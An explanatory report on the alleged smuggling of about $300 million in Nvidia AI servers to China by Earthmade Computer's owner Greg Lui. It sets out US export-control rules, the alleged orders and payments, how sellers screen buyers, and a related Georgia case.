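# The Greg Lui case: the October 2026 arrest over $300 million in Nvidia AI servers allegedly smuggled to China

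## The arrest, the servers and the export rules of 2023 and 2024

On October 1, 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company in City of Industry, California. Two days earlier, a federal grand jury had indicted him for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of computer servers to China, a figure from the Department of Justice press release *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). According to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others bought the servers through Earthmade, shipped them to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and then sent them on to China without the licenses US law requires. The three counts are conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors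 have not yet proved any of these allegations at trial, and the law presumes Lui innocent.

Much of the case depends on how the export rules treated different destinations. In 2023 and 2024 an American company could lawfully ship a powerful AI server to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur without U.S. government permission. Sending the same machine from Kuala Lumpur to China required a license, which the government had announced it would normally refuse.

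### AI servers and the GPUs inside them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images for video games. Developers now use them more than any other type of chip to train and run AI models, because training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which also breaks down into many small calculations. An AI server is a computer built around several data-center GPUs, often eight, and sold as one unit that also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling.

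Developers want several GPUs in one machine because a large model does not fit in the memory of one GPU. Under a common training method, each of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up about 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the correction computed at each training step, and 12 for a more precise copy and some running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, not counting the training data. One Nvidia H100, the best-known data-center GPU of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and eight have 640.

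The connections matter about as much as the memory. After each training step the GPUs combine their corrections, and a GPU waiting for data over a slow link does no useful work. Inside an eight-GPU H100 server, each chip can exchange data with the others at up to 900 gigabytes per second, many times the speed of an ordinary network cable. These servers are the usual building block for clusters, and developers of the largest models join hundreds or thousands of them. A buyer who can get enough of them can assemble a serious training system without more specialized hardware.

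The export rules came to cover Nvidia gaming hardware as well as data-center chips. The A100, introduced in 2020, and its successor, the H100, introduced in 2022, are data-center chips made for AI work. The RTX 4090, also from 2022, is a gaming card for desktop computers. It has 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links between GPUs, but its raw calculating speed is slightly above the A100's. It cost about $1,600 at launch, while an H100 cost tens of thousands of dollars. Its speed and price made it attractive for smaller AI jobs. Nvidia has since released much faster chips, but during the period of the alleged shipments, most AI developers were trying to buy the H100.

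The Department of Justice did not name the servers' manufacturer when it announced the arrest. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) found that Earthmade's website listed a wide range of Supermicro-based servers, a single Dell model, and several Nvidia products that the company appeared to resell.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules determine which goods need a license for which destinations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS this authority and makes willful violations of the rules a crime.

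Most goods leave the United States without a license. An exporter first checks the item against the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive goods in which every entry has a code, a technical description and the countries to which the restriction applies. If the item fits the description and is going to one of those countries, the exporter needs an export license, which is permission from BIS to send that item to that destination or buyer. BIS also publishes license exceptions, which let an exporter send an item without applying if certain conditions hold. It announces in advance how it is inclined to decide applications, and a "presumption of denial" means that an applicant should expect a refusal.

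An item that needs no license for export to a country may still need one for certain end users there. The end user is the party that will use the goods, rather than the broker who orders them or the shipper who moves them. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that need special permission to receive US goods, and it has other rules for particular kinds of user.

An American-made server remains subject to the EAR wherever it is, regardless of the owner's nationality. If a Malaysian company ships one to a buyer in China, that is a re-export, meaning a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it needs a license if the rules require one for that item and destination. Giving the server to a new end user in the same country, which the regulations call an in-country transfer, can also require a license. Without these rules, anyone could evade a restriction on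 China by selling first to a company in another country.

Transshipment means moving goods through an intermediate country on the way to their destination. It is an ordinary part of trade, and Singapore is one of the world's main centers for it. Diversion means delivering controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Goods can be transshipped through Malaysia without being diverted, so the route alone does not establish a violation.

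The Department of Justice describes the GPUs in the Lui case as manufactured in the United States. Nvidia, an American company, designed the A100, H100 and RTX 4090 in-house, but outside foundries, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, fabricated them. Foreign fabrication probably gives a re-exporter little help, because BIS also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software under its "foreign direct product" rules. It created such a rule for advanced computing chips in 2022.

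### The restrictions of October 2022

Nvidia disclosed at the end of August 2022 that the US government had told it to get licenses before selling the A100 or H100 to China. On October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this requirement a general rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the control list, 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. Exporting or re-exporting these items to China, or transferring them within China, now required a license, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the controls to Macau from January 17, 2023. The Export Administration Regulations already treated Hong Kong as part of China.

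The government's stated reasons for the export rules were mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve military decision-making and autonomous military systems, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It also cited China's surveillance of its own citizens.

BIS nevertheless applied the license requirement to the whole country, not just its armed forces. A university in Shanghai needed a license for an H100 server just as a weapons laboratory did. An FBI official said in the Department of Justice release that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. That allegation bears on how serious the conduct was, but the basic license requirement would have been the same for a private Chinese company.

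The 2022 version of entry 3A090 covered only chips that had a high calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links but largely the same calculating speed for AI work, and could sell them in China without a license. The RTX 4090 was fast enough to meet the first test but lacked the fast links needed to meet the second.

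### The October 2023 rule and its formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with those substitutes a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which was published on October 25 and took effect for most purposes on November 17. BIS said it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. As the National Law Review noted, the new rule dropped the test of link speed, so a chip could now fall under the control because of its calculating speed alone.

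BIS measures that speed as "total processing performance", or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, usually 8 or 16 bits. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length makes scores at different bit lengths roughly comparable. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, and if different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

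The threshold is 4,800. In BIS's example, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16).

For the H100, the calculation starts from Nvidia's published specifications. The version used in eight-GPU servers has a headline rate of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. The rule counts only ordinary "dense" arithmetic, which halves the rate to about 989 trillion. Nvidia's figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of 989, or 494.5:

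**2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824**

That is about 3.3 times the threshold. The 8-bit mode gives practically the same answer. Applying the same method to Nvidia's figures for the other two products shows how differently they stand:

| GPU | Market | Dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Sale to China from November 17, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centers | 312 trillion | 4,992 | License, with a presumption of denial |
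| H100 | Data centers | 989 trillion | 15,824 | License, with a presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 330 trillion | 5,280 | License, or an exception after advance notice to BIS |

The A100 exceeds the limit by only 4 percent and the RTX 4090 by 10 percent.

A chip with a lower score could still fall under the strictest part of the control if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92. BIS defined performance density as TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters, excluding parts made with older, flat transistors. BIS was concerned that buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining more of the smaller data-center chips. The H100's TPP is well above the first threshold, so its density does not affect its status.

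BIS treated gaming cards more leniently. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers stayed outside entry 3A090 if its TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 was above that, but it could qualify for a new license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To use it for a sale to China, the seller needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS then had 25 days to review the notice with other agencies. The exception was unavailable for military end users. Data-center GPUs at the level of the A100 and H100 could not qualify.

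The Bureau of Industry and Security revised these exceptions on April 4, 2024, in the middle of the period the indictment covers. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) created a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for shipments that needed no advance notice, such as those to some countries other than China. It did not authorize shipments to China of servers with A100s or H100s.

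Servers with A100s or H100s needed a license for export to China throughout 2023 and 2024. The timing matters more for servers with RTX 4090s, because the performance-based control began to apply to them only on November 17, 2023.

Servers come under these rules through entry 4A090, which covers computers containing any chip that meets the limit in the strictest part of 3A090. The test applies to individual chips rather than the machine's total performance, so a server with one H100 is controlled in the same way as a server with eight. Some computers were already classified under other entries on the control list, for instance because of their encryption features, so BIS added paragraphs to nine other entries to apply the same restriction to them.

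The 2023 rule also required exporters to put the control-list codes for these chips and servers on the commercial invoice, the bill that accompanies the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted companies overseas to be able to recognize restricted items when they received them. A Malaysian trader with a correctly completed invoice would have had notice that the server was subject to American controls, even though bringing it into Malaysia had required no license.

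### Why Malaysia and Singapore needed no license

The new license requirement in the 2022 rule applied to China and, from January 2023, to Macau. BIS recognized that this left room for diversion through other countries, and in October 2023 it extended the requirement for servers to any country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 of the export regulations, unless the country was also in group A:5 or A:6.

These codes come from *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, a table that sorts countries into groups. Countries are in D:1 for national security reasons, in D:4 over missile technology concerns, and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo. BIS did not create these groups with AI chips in mind. Countries in A:5 and A:6 get more favorable treatment. China is in D:5. The enlarged list also included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam,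 among others, although BIS would start from a presumption of approval for most buyers in such countries.

Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the three D groups, and Singapore would have been exempt anyway because it belongs to A:6. An exporter in California would have found that H100 servers were on the control list but that shipping them to either country did not trigger the license requirement. This matches the prosecutors' account, as MyNewsLA reports it, that the servers went first to countries "where such licenses were not required".

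It is a little surprising that the Bureau of Industry and Security left the two countries out, because it wrote in the same document that it wanted to hinder diversion through third countries. The bureau used existing country groups, which exporters already knew. But a country's group reflected arms embargoes and missile programs, and had little to do with how easily someone could resell a server from there. The government returned to the question in 2025.

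The next step in the alleged route is legally different because a shipment from Kuala Lumpur to a buyer in Shenzhen is a re-export to a D:5 country. The license requirement covers re-exports just as it covers exports, and BIS would review the application under the same presumption of denial. It makes no difference that the server entered Malaysia lawfully, or that the company sending it onward is not American.

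### Buyers with headquarters in China

BIS made one important exception to the freedom to sell to countries like Malaysia. It had seen public reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and were using them in data centers outside China. From November 17, 2023, a new provision, section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations, required a license for advanced chips and servers going to countries outside the D groups if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The example in the rule is a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates elsewhere.

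A Malaysian address was therefore not enough to avoid the license requirement. For example, an American seller needed no license to ship ten H100 servers to a Malaysian-owned company for its own data center in Kuala Lumpur. The seller did need one if the company's ultimate parent was a holding company in Beijing, even if the servers would never leave Malaysia. Before November 17, the sale to the Beijing-owned company would not have needed a license under the 2022 chip controls, unless another restriction, such as the Entity List, applied to the buyer.

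The provision had limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it applied when the exporter had "knowledge" that the item was going to such a company. Under the EAR, an exporter who is aware of a high probability of this, or who deliberately avoids finding out, can also have knowledge. The headquarters test could still miss a front company, which appears as the buyer in order to hide the real one, because such a company can have Malaysian owners and a Malaysian registration and still intend to pass the goods to China. BIS also did not require a license whenever a Chinese customer rented computing power from a data center abroad, and instead asked cloud companies for comments on possible customer checks.

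### When the real destination is China

The lack of a license requirement for Malaysia applies only if Malaysia is the server's final destination. Under the EAR, an export that will pass through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination. A seller in California who sends a server to Kuala Lumpur knowing that it will continue to Shenzhen is exporting to China and needs the license before the server leaves the United States.

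The same route can therefore have different legal consequences. A Malaysian company might buy a server for its own use, change its plans six months later and sell it without a license to a Chinese customer. The original export would have been lawful, and the re-export would be the violation. If the American seller and the Malaysian company had agreed on the Chinese customer from the start, the first shipment would have been unlawful too.

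Prosecutors put the Lui case in the second category. They allege that Lui and his co-conspirators gave US manufacturers false documents naming permissible end users and destinations, which would have made exports to China look like sales that needed no license. Records showing that the servers eventually reached China would not prove the allegation without evidence of what Lui knew when the servers left Los Angeles.

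## Orders, shipments and payments alleged from October 2023 onward

Most public information about individual transactions comes from the indictment, as reported by the Department of Justice and the press. MyNewsLA and *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, both describe in some detail an order for 27 servers in January 2024 and give a total for the money Earthmade received from Malaysia. An Epoch Times article and an investor website also cover two later orders, the nature of the Malaysian customers, how the payments were split between them, and some of Earthmade's background.

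The Epoch Times is a US newspaper founded by followers of the Falun Gong religious movement, and it is strongly hostile to the Chinese government, so its reporting calls for some care. But the fuller accounts match the other reports where they can be compared. For example, the separate payments listed for the two Malaysian companies add up to the total in the other reports. The April and July 2024 orders have weaker support than the January order because they do not appear in the wire and local reports.

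### Earthmade and its two Malaysian customers

The alleged conduct began in October 2023, the month of the stricter chip rule. According to the more detailed accounts, Earthmade was founded that November, so any involvement it had in 2023 could have lasted two months at most.

Earthmade existed for no more than about two weeks before the new control took effect on November 17, so nearly all the servers it could have shipped, whether they held H100s or RTX 4090s, fell under that control.

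The same accounts link Earthmade to a company called Coindigger. The name suggests cryptocurrency mining, a business that also buys GPUs in bulk, but a name is weak evidence of what a company did. The link may help explain how Earthmade grew so fast. Earthmade allegedly placed a multimillion-dollar order within about two months of its founding, and it had taken in more than $176 million before its first anniversary. A new reseller would normally need time to find customers and persuade manufacturers to supply scarce equipment. If Coindigger was an older business, it might have provided some of those contacts.

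*US alleges California man smuggled export-controlled servers to China*, a Reuters report (Singh, 2026), describes Earthmade as a "closely held corporation". Such companies have few owners and do not sell shares to the public, so they generally publish no accounts that outsiders could use to check the alleged sales. Singh could not reach Lui for comment, and Earthmade did not immediately respond. When Kovar called the company, a recording asked callers to leave a message for "Greg".

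Earthmade's two customers in the alleged scheme were Malaysian companies. The more detailed accounts identify one as a lumber and plywood business and describe the other as a front company. IANS and Kovar call both "shipping companies", and MyNewsLA refers to companies "involved in shipments".

MyNewsLA's wording is probably the safest, since it fits both a freight company and a plywood trader that received servers and passed them on. Under any of the descriptions, both companies are more likely to have been intermediaries than end users, and prosecutors appear to treat them that way. A timber business has no obvious need for machines that cost more than $250,000 each and are built mainly to train and run AI models, and a freight company handles goods for other people.

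Selling to an intermediary was not illegal in itself. Prosecutors allege, however, that Lui knew the true end users were in China.

### The 27 servers, January to March 2024

Prosecutors allege that in January 2024 Lui submitted a purchase order to a US manufacturer for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* identifies the controlled components as Nvidia's. According to fuller accounts, the servers held H100s.

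Lui and a co-conspirator then allegedly arranged to ship the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air according to the fuller accounts. Air freight would be unsurprising for goods this valuable. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 27 machines of that weight would total roughly 3.5 tonnes before packaging, a modest load for a cargo plane.

According to prosecutors, the packing list sent with the shipment indicated that the servers contained export-controlled GPUs that could not go to China without a license. Anyone who read it in Los Angeles or Kuala Lumpur would have learned of the restriction, even if they knew nothing about American export law. This does not establish that Lui read it.

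In March 2024, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had been transshipped to a buyer in China. The press reports do not explain why the co-conspirator wrote or which part of the government the official worked for. The official may have asked where the servers were. Malaysian and US rules differed, and someone thinking only about Malaysian law might not have seen the answer as an admission.

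The email is the most direct evidence in the public accounts that these servers left Malaysia for China. Lui allegedly placed the order no earlier than January 1, and the email came no later than March 31, so the purchase, the flight and the onward shipment all took place within three months. A Malaysian company that bought the servers for its own data center would have had little time to install them, use them and decide to sell. The timing is consistent with the allegation that China was the destination from the start, but also with a Malaysian trader who quickly found a Chinese customer and did not tell the American seller.

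The reports describe the recipient only as a China-based buyer, which could be a private company, a university or a state body. An FBI official went further, saying that Lui allegedly sold technology to the Chinese government.

### The orders of April and July 2024

According to the fuller accounts, the next order, in April 2024, was for 512 servers, about 19 times as many as in January. With eight GPUs in each, they would hold 4,096 GPUs. Both numbers are powers of two, and engineers often build AI clusters in powers of two, partly because the work is then easy to divide evenly. The order therefore looks more like the specification for one customer's cluster than stock for a trader to resell in small lots, though this is only a guess from the number of servers.

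According to the accounts, 92 of the 512 servers went from San Francisco to Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. The export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. If a server reached the city without a license, prosecutors would not have to trace it any further to show that it had arrived in a restricted destination.

The traced servers make up 18 percent of the order. The other 420 might have followed the same route in later shipments, taken a different one, or never left the manufacturer. Large H100 orders in early 2024 often took months to fill because demand exceeded supply, so all 512 servers may not have reached China in the spring of 2024.

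An order for 100 servers followed in July. The papers listed a "Jackie Lui" as the buyer's chief executive. Lui is a fairly common Cantonese name, and the shared surname does not establish that Jackie Lui and Greg Lui are related, or what part, if any, a person by that name played.

The fuller accounts also report an allegation that the scheme used another person's identity. A real identity could help a buyer pass a seller's customer checks, because a search can turn up an address, a work history and a clean record, while a search for an invented executive may find nothing. The allegation is more serious than an incorrect company name on a form because it is harder to explain as a clerical mistake.

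### The payments

Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from the two Malaysian companies from January through October 2024. More detailed accounts say one company paid more than $80 million and the other more than $96 million. Earthmade then paid US manufacturers.

The monthly average over those ten months is $17.6 million, enough for more than two orders the size of the one in January. Even the smaller of the two totals would be a very large purchase for a lumber and plywood business. The company may have used its own money to make an expensive move into an unrelated industry, or someone else may have funded it, in which case investigators would want to know who. If the real buyers were in China, as alleged, the money may have started there, but the payments described publicly begin in Malaysia.

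The money moved as it would with any reseller, which collects from its customer, pays the manufacturer and keeps the difference. Even a low markup could have earned Earthmade a substantial amount. If it charged its customers a hypothetical 5 percent more than it paid for the servers, it would have kept about $8.4 million of the $176 million before shipping and other costs.

Transfers of this kind indicate that the alleged trade went well beyond the 27 servers in the January order, but they do not show where the servers went. Investigators can also compare the bank records with purchase orders and shipping papers. For instance, a payment from Malaysia shortly before Earthmade paid a manufacturer for a particular batch of servers would help connect that batch to a customer.

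### How many servers and GPUs the money could buy

The January order allows a rough estimate of how many machines the figure of more than $300 million represents. The estimate below is an illustration, not a count from the indictment.

**$7.6 million ÷ 27 servers = about $281,000 per server**

**27 servers × 8 GPUs = 216 GPUs**

Eight GPUs per server is an assumption, but the price supports it. With eight, each GPU would have cost about $35,000, including its share of the processors, memory, networking and chassis. Buyers at the time commonly paid around $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100 alone. With only four, each would have cost about $70,000, which seems too high.

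At the January price, the whole alleged scheme would come to:

**$300 million ÷ $281,000 = about 1,070 servers**

**1,070 servers × 8 GPUs = about 8,500 GPUs**

For comparison, Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024. The alleged shipments would have amounted to roughly half of that cluster if they all contained H100s and all went to one buyer, but neither condition is established.

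The same price gives a rough value for the later orders:

| Order in 2024 | Servers | GPUs, at eight per server | Value at the January price | Servers traced onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | 216 | $7.6 million | 27, to a buyer in China |
| April | 512 | 4,096 | about $144 million | 92, to Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong |
| July | 100 | 800 | about $28 million | none |
| Total | 639 | 5,112 | about $180 million | 119 |

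The three orders total $180 million, close to the $176 million that the Malaysian companies allegedly paid. But if those payments were for these orders alone, Earthmade would have spent about $4 million more than it received, and a reseller needs to receive more than it spends. The later servers may have been cheaper, the manufacturers may not have delivered all of them, or other customers may have paid for some. The payments may also have covered orders that the public accounts do not describe.

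The $176 million is about 59 percent of $300 million, but its share of the scheme is only approximate because the two figures may measure different things. The $176 million is money Earthmade received from customers, while the $300 million is the value of the servers, which prosecutors could have calculated from either the manufacturers' prices or Earthmade's. The difference of about $124 million would buy roughly 440 servers at the January price. Some of it could reflect sales to other customers, or payments after October 2024. Some could also reflect shipments through Singapore, which prosecutors name as one of the countries on the route, though neither of the traced shipments is described as passing through it.

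Prosecutors have publicly described a path beyond the United States for only 119 servers, the 27 from January and the 92 from April. These would be worth about $33 million at the January price and make up about 11 percent of the estimated 1,070. So far, the public case for the full $300 million relies mostly on totals. Prosecutors may well have records for many more servers, since an indictment usually gives examples rather than every transaction.

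The GPU estimate is rougher than the dollar estimate because the alleged scheme also involved chips other than the H100. If a tenth of the $300 million was spent on servers with eight RTX 4090s each, at an assumed $40,000 per server, that $30 million would have bought 750 servers containing 6,000 GPUs. The remaining $270 million would have bought about 7,700 H100s, for a total of around 13,700 GPUs instead of 8,500.

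Computing power would increase much less. By the measure in BIS's rules, an RTX 4090 has about a third of the processing performance of an H100, so the 6,000 gaming cards would equal about 2,000 H100s. The mixed purchase would have about 60 percent more GPUs than the all-H100 purchase but only about 13 percent more total performance. The gaming cards' slower connections would also make some of that performance hard to use for training large models.

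The price per server is also uncertain. At $250,000 each, $300 million would buy 1,200 servers, and at $300,000 it would buy 1,000. If the $300 million is what customers paid, and Earthmade added 10 percent to the manufacturers' prices, the number at the January price falls to about 970. For H100 servers, a reasonable estimate is therefore about 1,000 machines and 8,000 to 10,000 GPUs. This could be badly wrong, mainly because the servers may not all have used H100s.

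## How sellers checked their buyers in the same months

Earthmade bought its servers from US manufacturers, which had their own reasons to ask where the machines would end up. Prosecutors say Lui and others answered with false documents. In the same months, three other people allegedly tried to buy a similar number of servers in the name of a Thai company, but failed because of the sellers' questions.

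### What a manufacturer had to do before a sale

Thailand, like Malaysia, was outside the country groups that triggered the license requirement. A manufacturer shipping H100 servers to either country still had to make sure that neither the buyer nor the real destination required one.

Sellers usually began by checking names. The US government publishes a combined list of people and organizations under export restrictions or sanctions, and large companies use software to compare it with every party to a sale. Sellers can choose their own method under the regulations, but BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed sale to a listed buyer even if the company did not recognize the name. In 2024 the maximum civil fine was about $365,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Name checks do little to catch a new front company, because the government has not had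 time to list it.

The seller would then ask who would use the servers and where. The regulations did not generally require a signed statement of this for a sale that needed no license, but manufacturers often asked for one, partly because it would help them show good faith if the goods later turned up in China.

Before the goods left the country, the exporter had to file Electronic Export Information, a record in a government database, for nearly any shipment containing more than $2,500 worth of one type of product. The record lists the foreign recipient, the country of final destination, the value, and either a license number or a code meaning the shipment needs no license. For air freight, the deadline is two hours before departure. Giving a false destination can be an offense in itself.

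The exporter is not always the manufacturer. In the January 2024 order, Lui and a co-conspirator allegedly arranged the flight to Kuala Lumpur themselves. If so, Earthmade was probably the exporter and had to file the data, and the manufacturer needed no export license because it had only sold 27 servers to a company in California. But General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations forbids anyone to sell or forward an item, even within the United States, knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur.

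### Warning signs, and which of them bind a seller

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the regulations, sellers have no general duty to verify what a customer tells them if nothing looks suspicious. Once a warning sign appears, which BIS calls a "red flag", they have a duty to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the seller should drop the sale or take it to BIS. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling salespeople to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods will go.

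BIS's general list of warning signs is much older than the AI chip controls. It includes customers who will not discuss the end use, have little business background, offer cash for something buyers normally finance, or turn down routine installation and maintenance. It also includes orders that name a freight company as the final destination and products that do not suit the buyer's business. BIS has used the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

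On May 13, 2025, BIS published guidance on AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It advised sellers to check who owned a customer and when it was incorporated, and to be more careful if that was after October 2022, when the chip controls began. It also told them to check whether a data center had the power, cooling and space to run the equipment.

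The data center check is useful because a buyer cannot easily pass it by filling out a form. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 512 of them would need about 5 megawatts, not counting cooling. A company with that much capacity should be able to show an electricity contract or a lease, and a seller can send someone to see the building.

| Step before a sale | Status |
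|---|---|
| Get a license for China, or for a buyer elsewhere known to have its headquarters in China | Binding |
| Refuse unlicensed sales to parties on the Entity List | Binding, but the seller chooses how to screen |
| File export data | Binding on the exporter |
| Get a signed end-user statement for a license-free sale | Generally advice |
| Ask questions when a warning sign appears | A duty according to BIS's guidance, which it enforces mainly through the rules on "knowledge" |
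| Check a buyer's incorporation date or a data center's power supply | Advice, published in May 2025 |

A seller does not break the law merely by overlooking a warning sign on BIS's lists. But the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so prosecutors can use an ignored warning sign as evidence that the seller knew what was happening.

The 2025 guidance came after all the orders described in the Lui case, so it would be unfair to judge the manufacturers by it. But the older list already covered inexperienced buyers and products that did not fit the buyer's business.

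### The order for 750 servers

The most detailed public example of these checks comes from a Northern District of Georgia case announced in March 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta began working together in May 2023. They allegedly planned to buy servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies and send the servers to China through Thailand.

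All three had their own businesses. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, a report in CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, describes English's company as a computer equipment distributor and Kelly's as a consultancy for foreign startups. Zheng's company supposedly sold fitness electronics.

In June 2023, Kelly told the others in a group chat that "they" needed more details about English's company, including its customers and revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." The next month, Zheng wrote about the price of the chips in China. Prosecutors treat that message as evidence that all three knew where the servers were going. CRN reports that in another message English wanted a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on and worried about losing a partnership with the server maker. A defense lawyer could cite that message, though it is hard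 to reconcile with English's remark about faking company details.

In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, purportedly for a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a license for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements.

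The certificate evidently satisfied the server maker for a while. The order was still active about three months later, in January 2024, when English made a partial payment of more than $20 million.

That month, English and the server maker were emailing about an upcoming compliance review, and English asked the company to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The server maker replied that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. It added that US companies faced restrictions on selling to businesses headquartered in China.

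The chip maker carried out its own review in early February and could not verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees also voiced suspicions about the sale, according to CRN, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the payment without completing the sale.

Two companies therefore checked the same buyer, and the second did not rely on the first company's check. The chip maker could also stop the sale by withholding its GPUs, which the server maker needed to deliver the 600 machines.

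CRN inferred that the server maker was Supermicro, of San Jose, because a redacted purchase order listed one of the company's model numbers. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro of wrongdoing in the Georgia case. Nvidia effectively confirmed that it was the chip maker when it told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

The purchase order carried the date December 29, 2023, and covered 232 servers for $61,788,560, well below the figures prosecutors give for the October order. It may have been a first installment. The payment fits that reading, since $20 million is about a third of $61.8 million, a plausible deposit, but only 12 percent of $170 million. The price per server also allows a comparison with Earthmade:

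**$61,788,560 ÷ 232 servers = $266,330 per server**

This is about 5 percent below the $281,000 that Earthmade allegedly agreed to pay in January. The two buyers apparently wanted similar equipment at the going rate, and neither price gave the sellers reason for suspicion.

### A second attempt, and the prosecution

In March 2024, after the refund, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China and the profits available. Zheng told Kelly to remove every reference to China. When Kelly said that others had already received similar information, Zheng replied that nobody could use talk as evidence against them. Almost two years later, officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport and found the group chat on Kelly's phone.

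In April 2024, English placed an order with the same server maker for 500 servers, this time for a second Thai company, and signed another end-user certification. This deal also failed. CRN gives the order as 500 GPUs, but the US Department of Justice describes 500 servers, which would hold several thousand GPUs.

It is somewhat surprising that English could sign a second certificate with the server maker when it had just refunded $20 million over doubts about the first. The server maker may have seen Zheng as the problem and English as a legitimate reseller. It may also have been helping investigators by then, since BIS had received a tip about English's company in early 2024.

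Accounts of how investigators learned of the scheme differ. CRN, which obtained the court document, reports that someone anonymously emailed BIS screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. *‘Do Not Mention China’* (Lucas, 2026), an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, says the complaint credits Nvidia and Supermicro with alerting the authorities. Both could be true if the anonymous sender worked for one of the companies, but neither account establishes this. If the sender was an outsider, the investigation did not start with the companies, although they stopped the sale.

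Prosecutors filed criminal complaints on March 20, 2026. A complaint is a sworn accusation that a judge approves before a grand jury has considered the case. Police arrested Zheng on March 22, and prosecutors asked the court to deny bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. There appears to be no public report of a plea or verdict since then, and the law presumes all three innocent.

### Why the Earthmade orders allegedly went through

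Earthmade's 27 servers had allegedly reached China by the end of March 2024, within about two months of the Georgia order's collapse. Both cases involved H100-class machines, an American intermediary, a Southeast Asian company as the apparent customer, and paperwork that allegedly named a false end user.

One obvious difference was that English's email showed the server maker that a Chinese company was involved in a supposedly Thai purchase. Nothing comparable has become public about Earthmade, whose suppliers may have seen only an American reseller and a set of forms. Even so, the Georgia order was already due for a compliance review when English sent the email, and the chip maker's failure to verify the Thai company might have stopped the order without it.

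Order size may also have mattered. English began with 750 servers, while the first Earthmade order described publicly was for 27. A small order probably attracts less scrutiny, and if it goes smoothly, the buyer has a record as a customer. This does not explain how Earthmade could order 512 servers in April.

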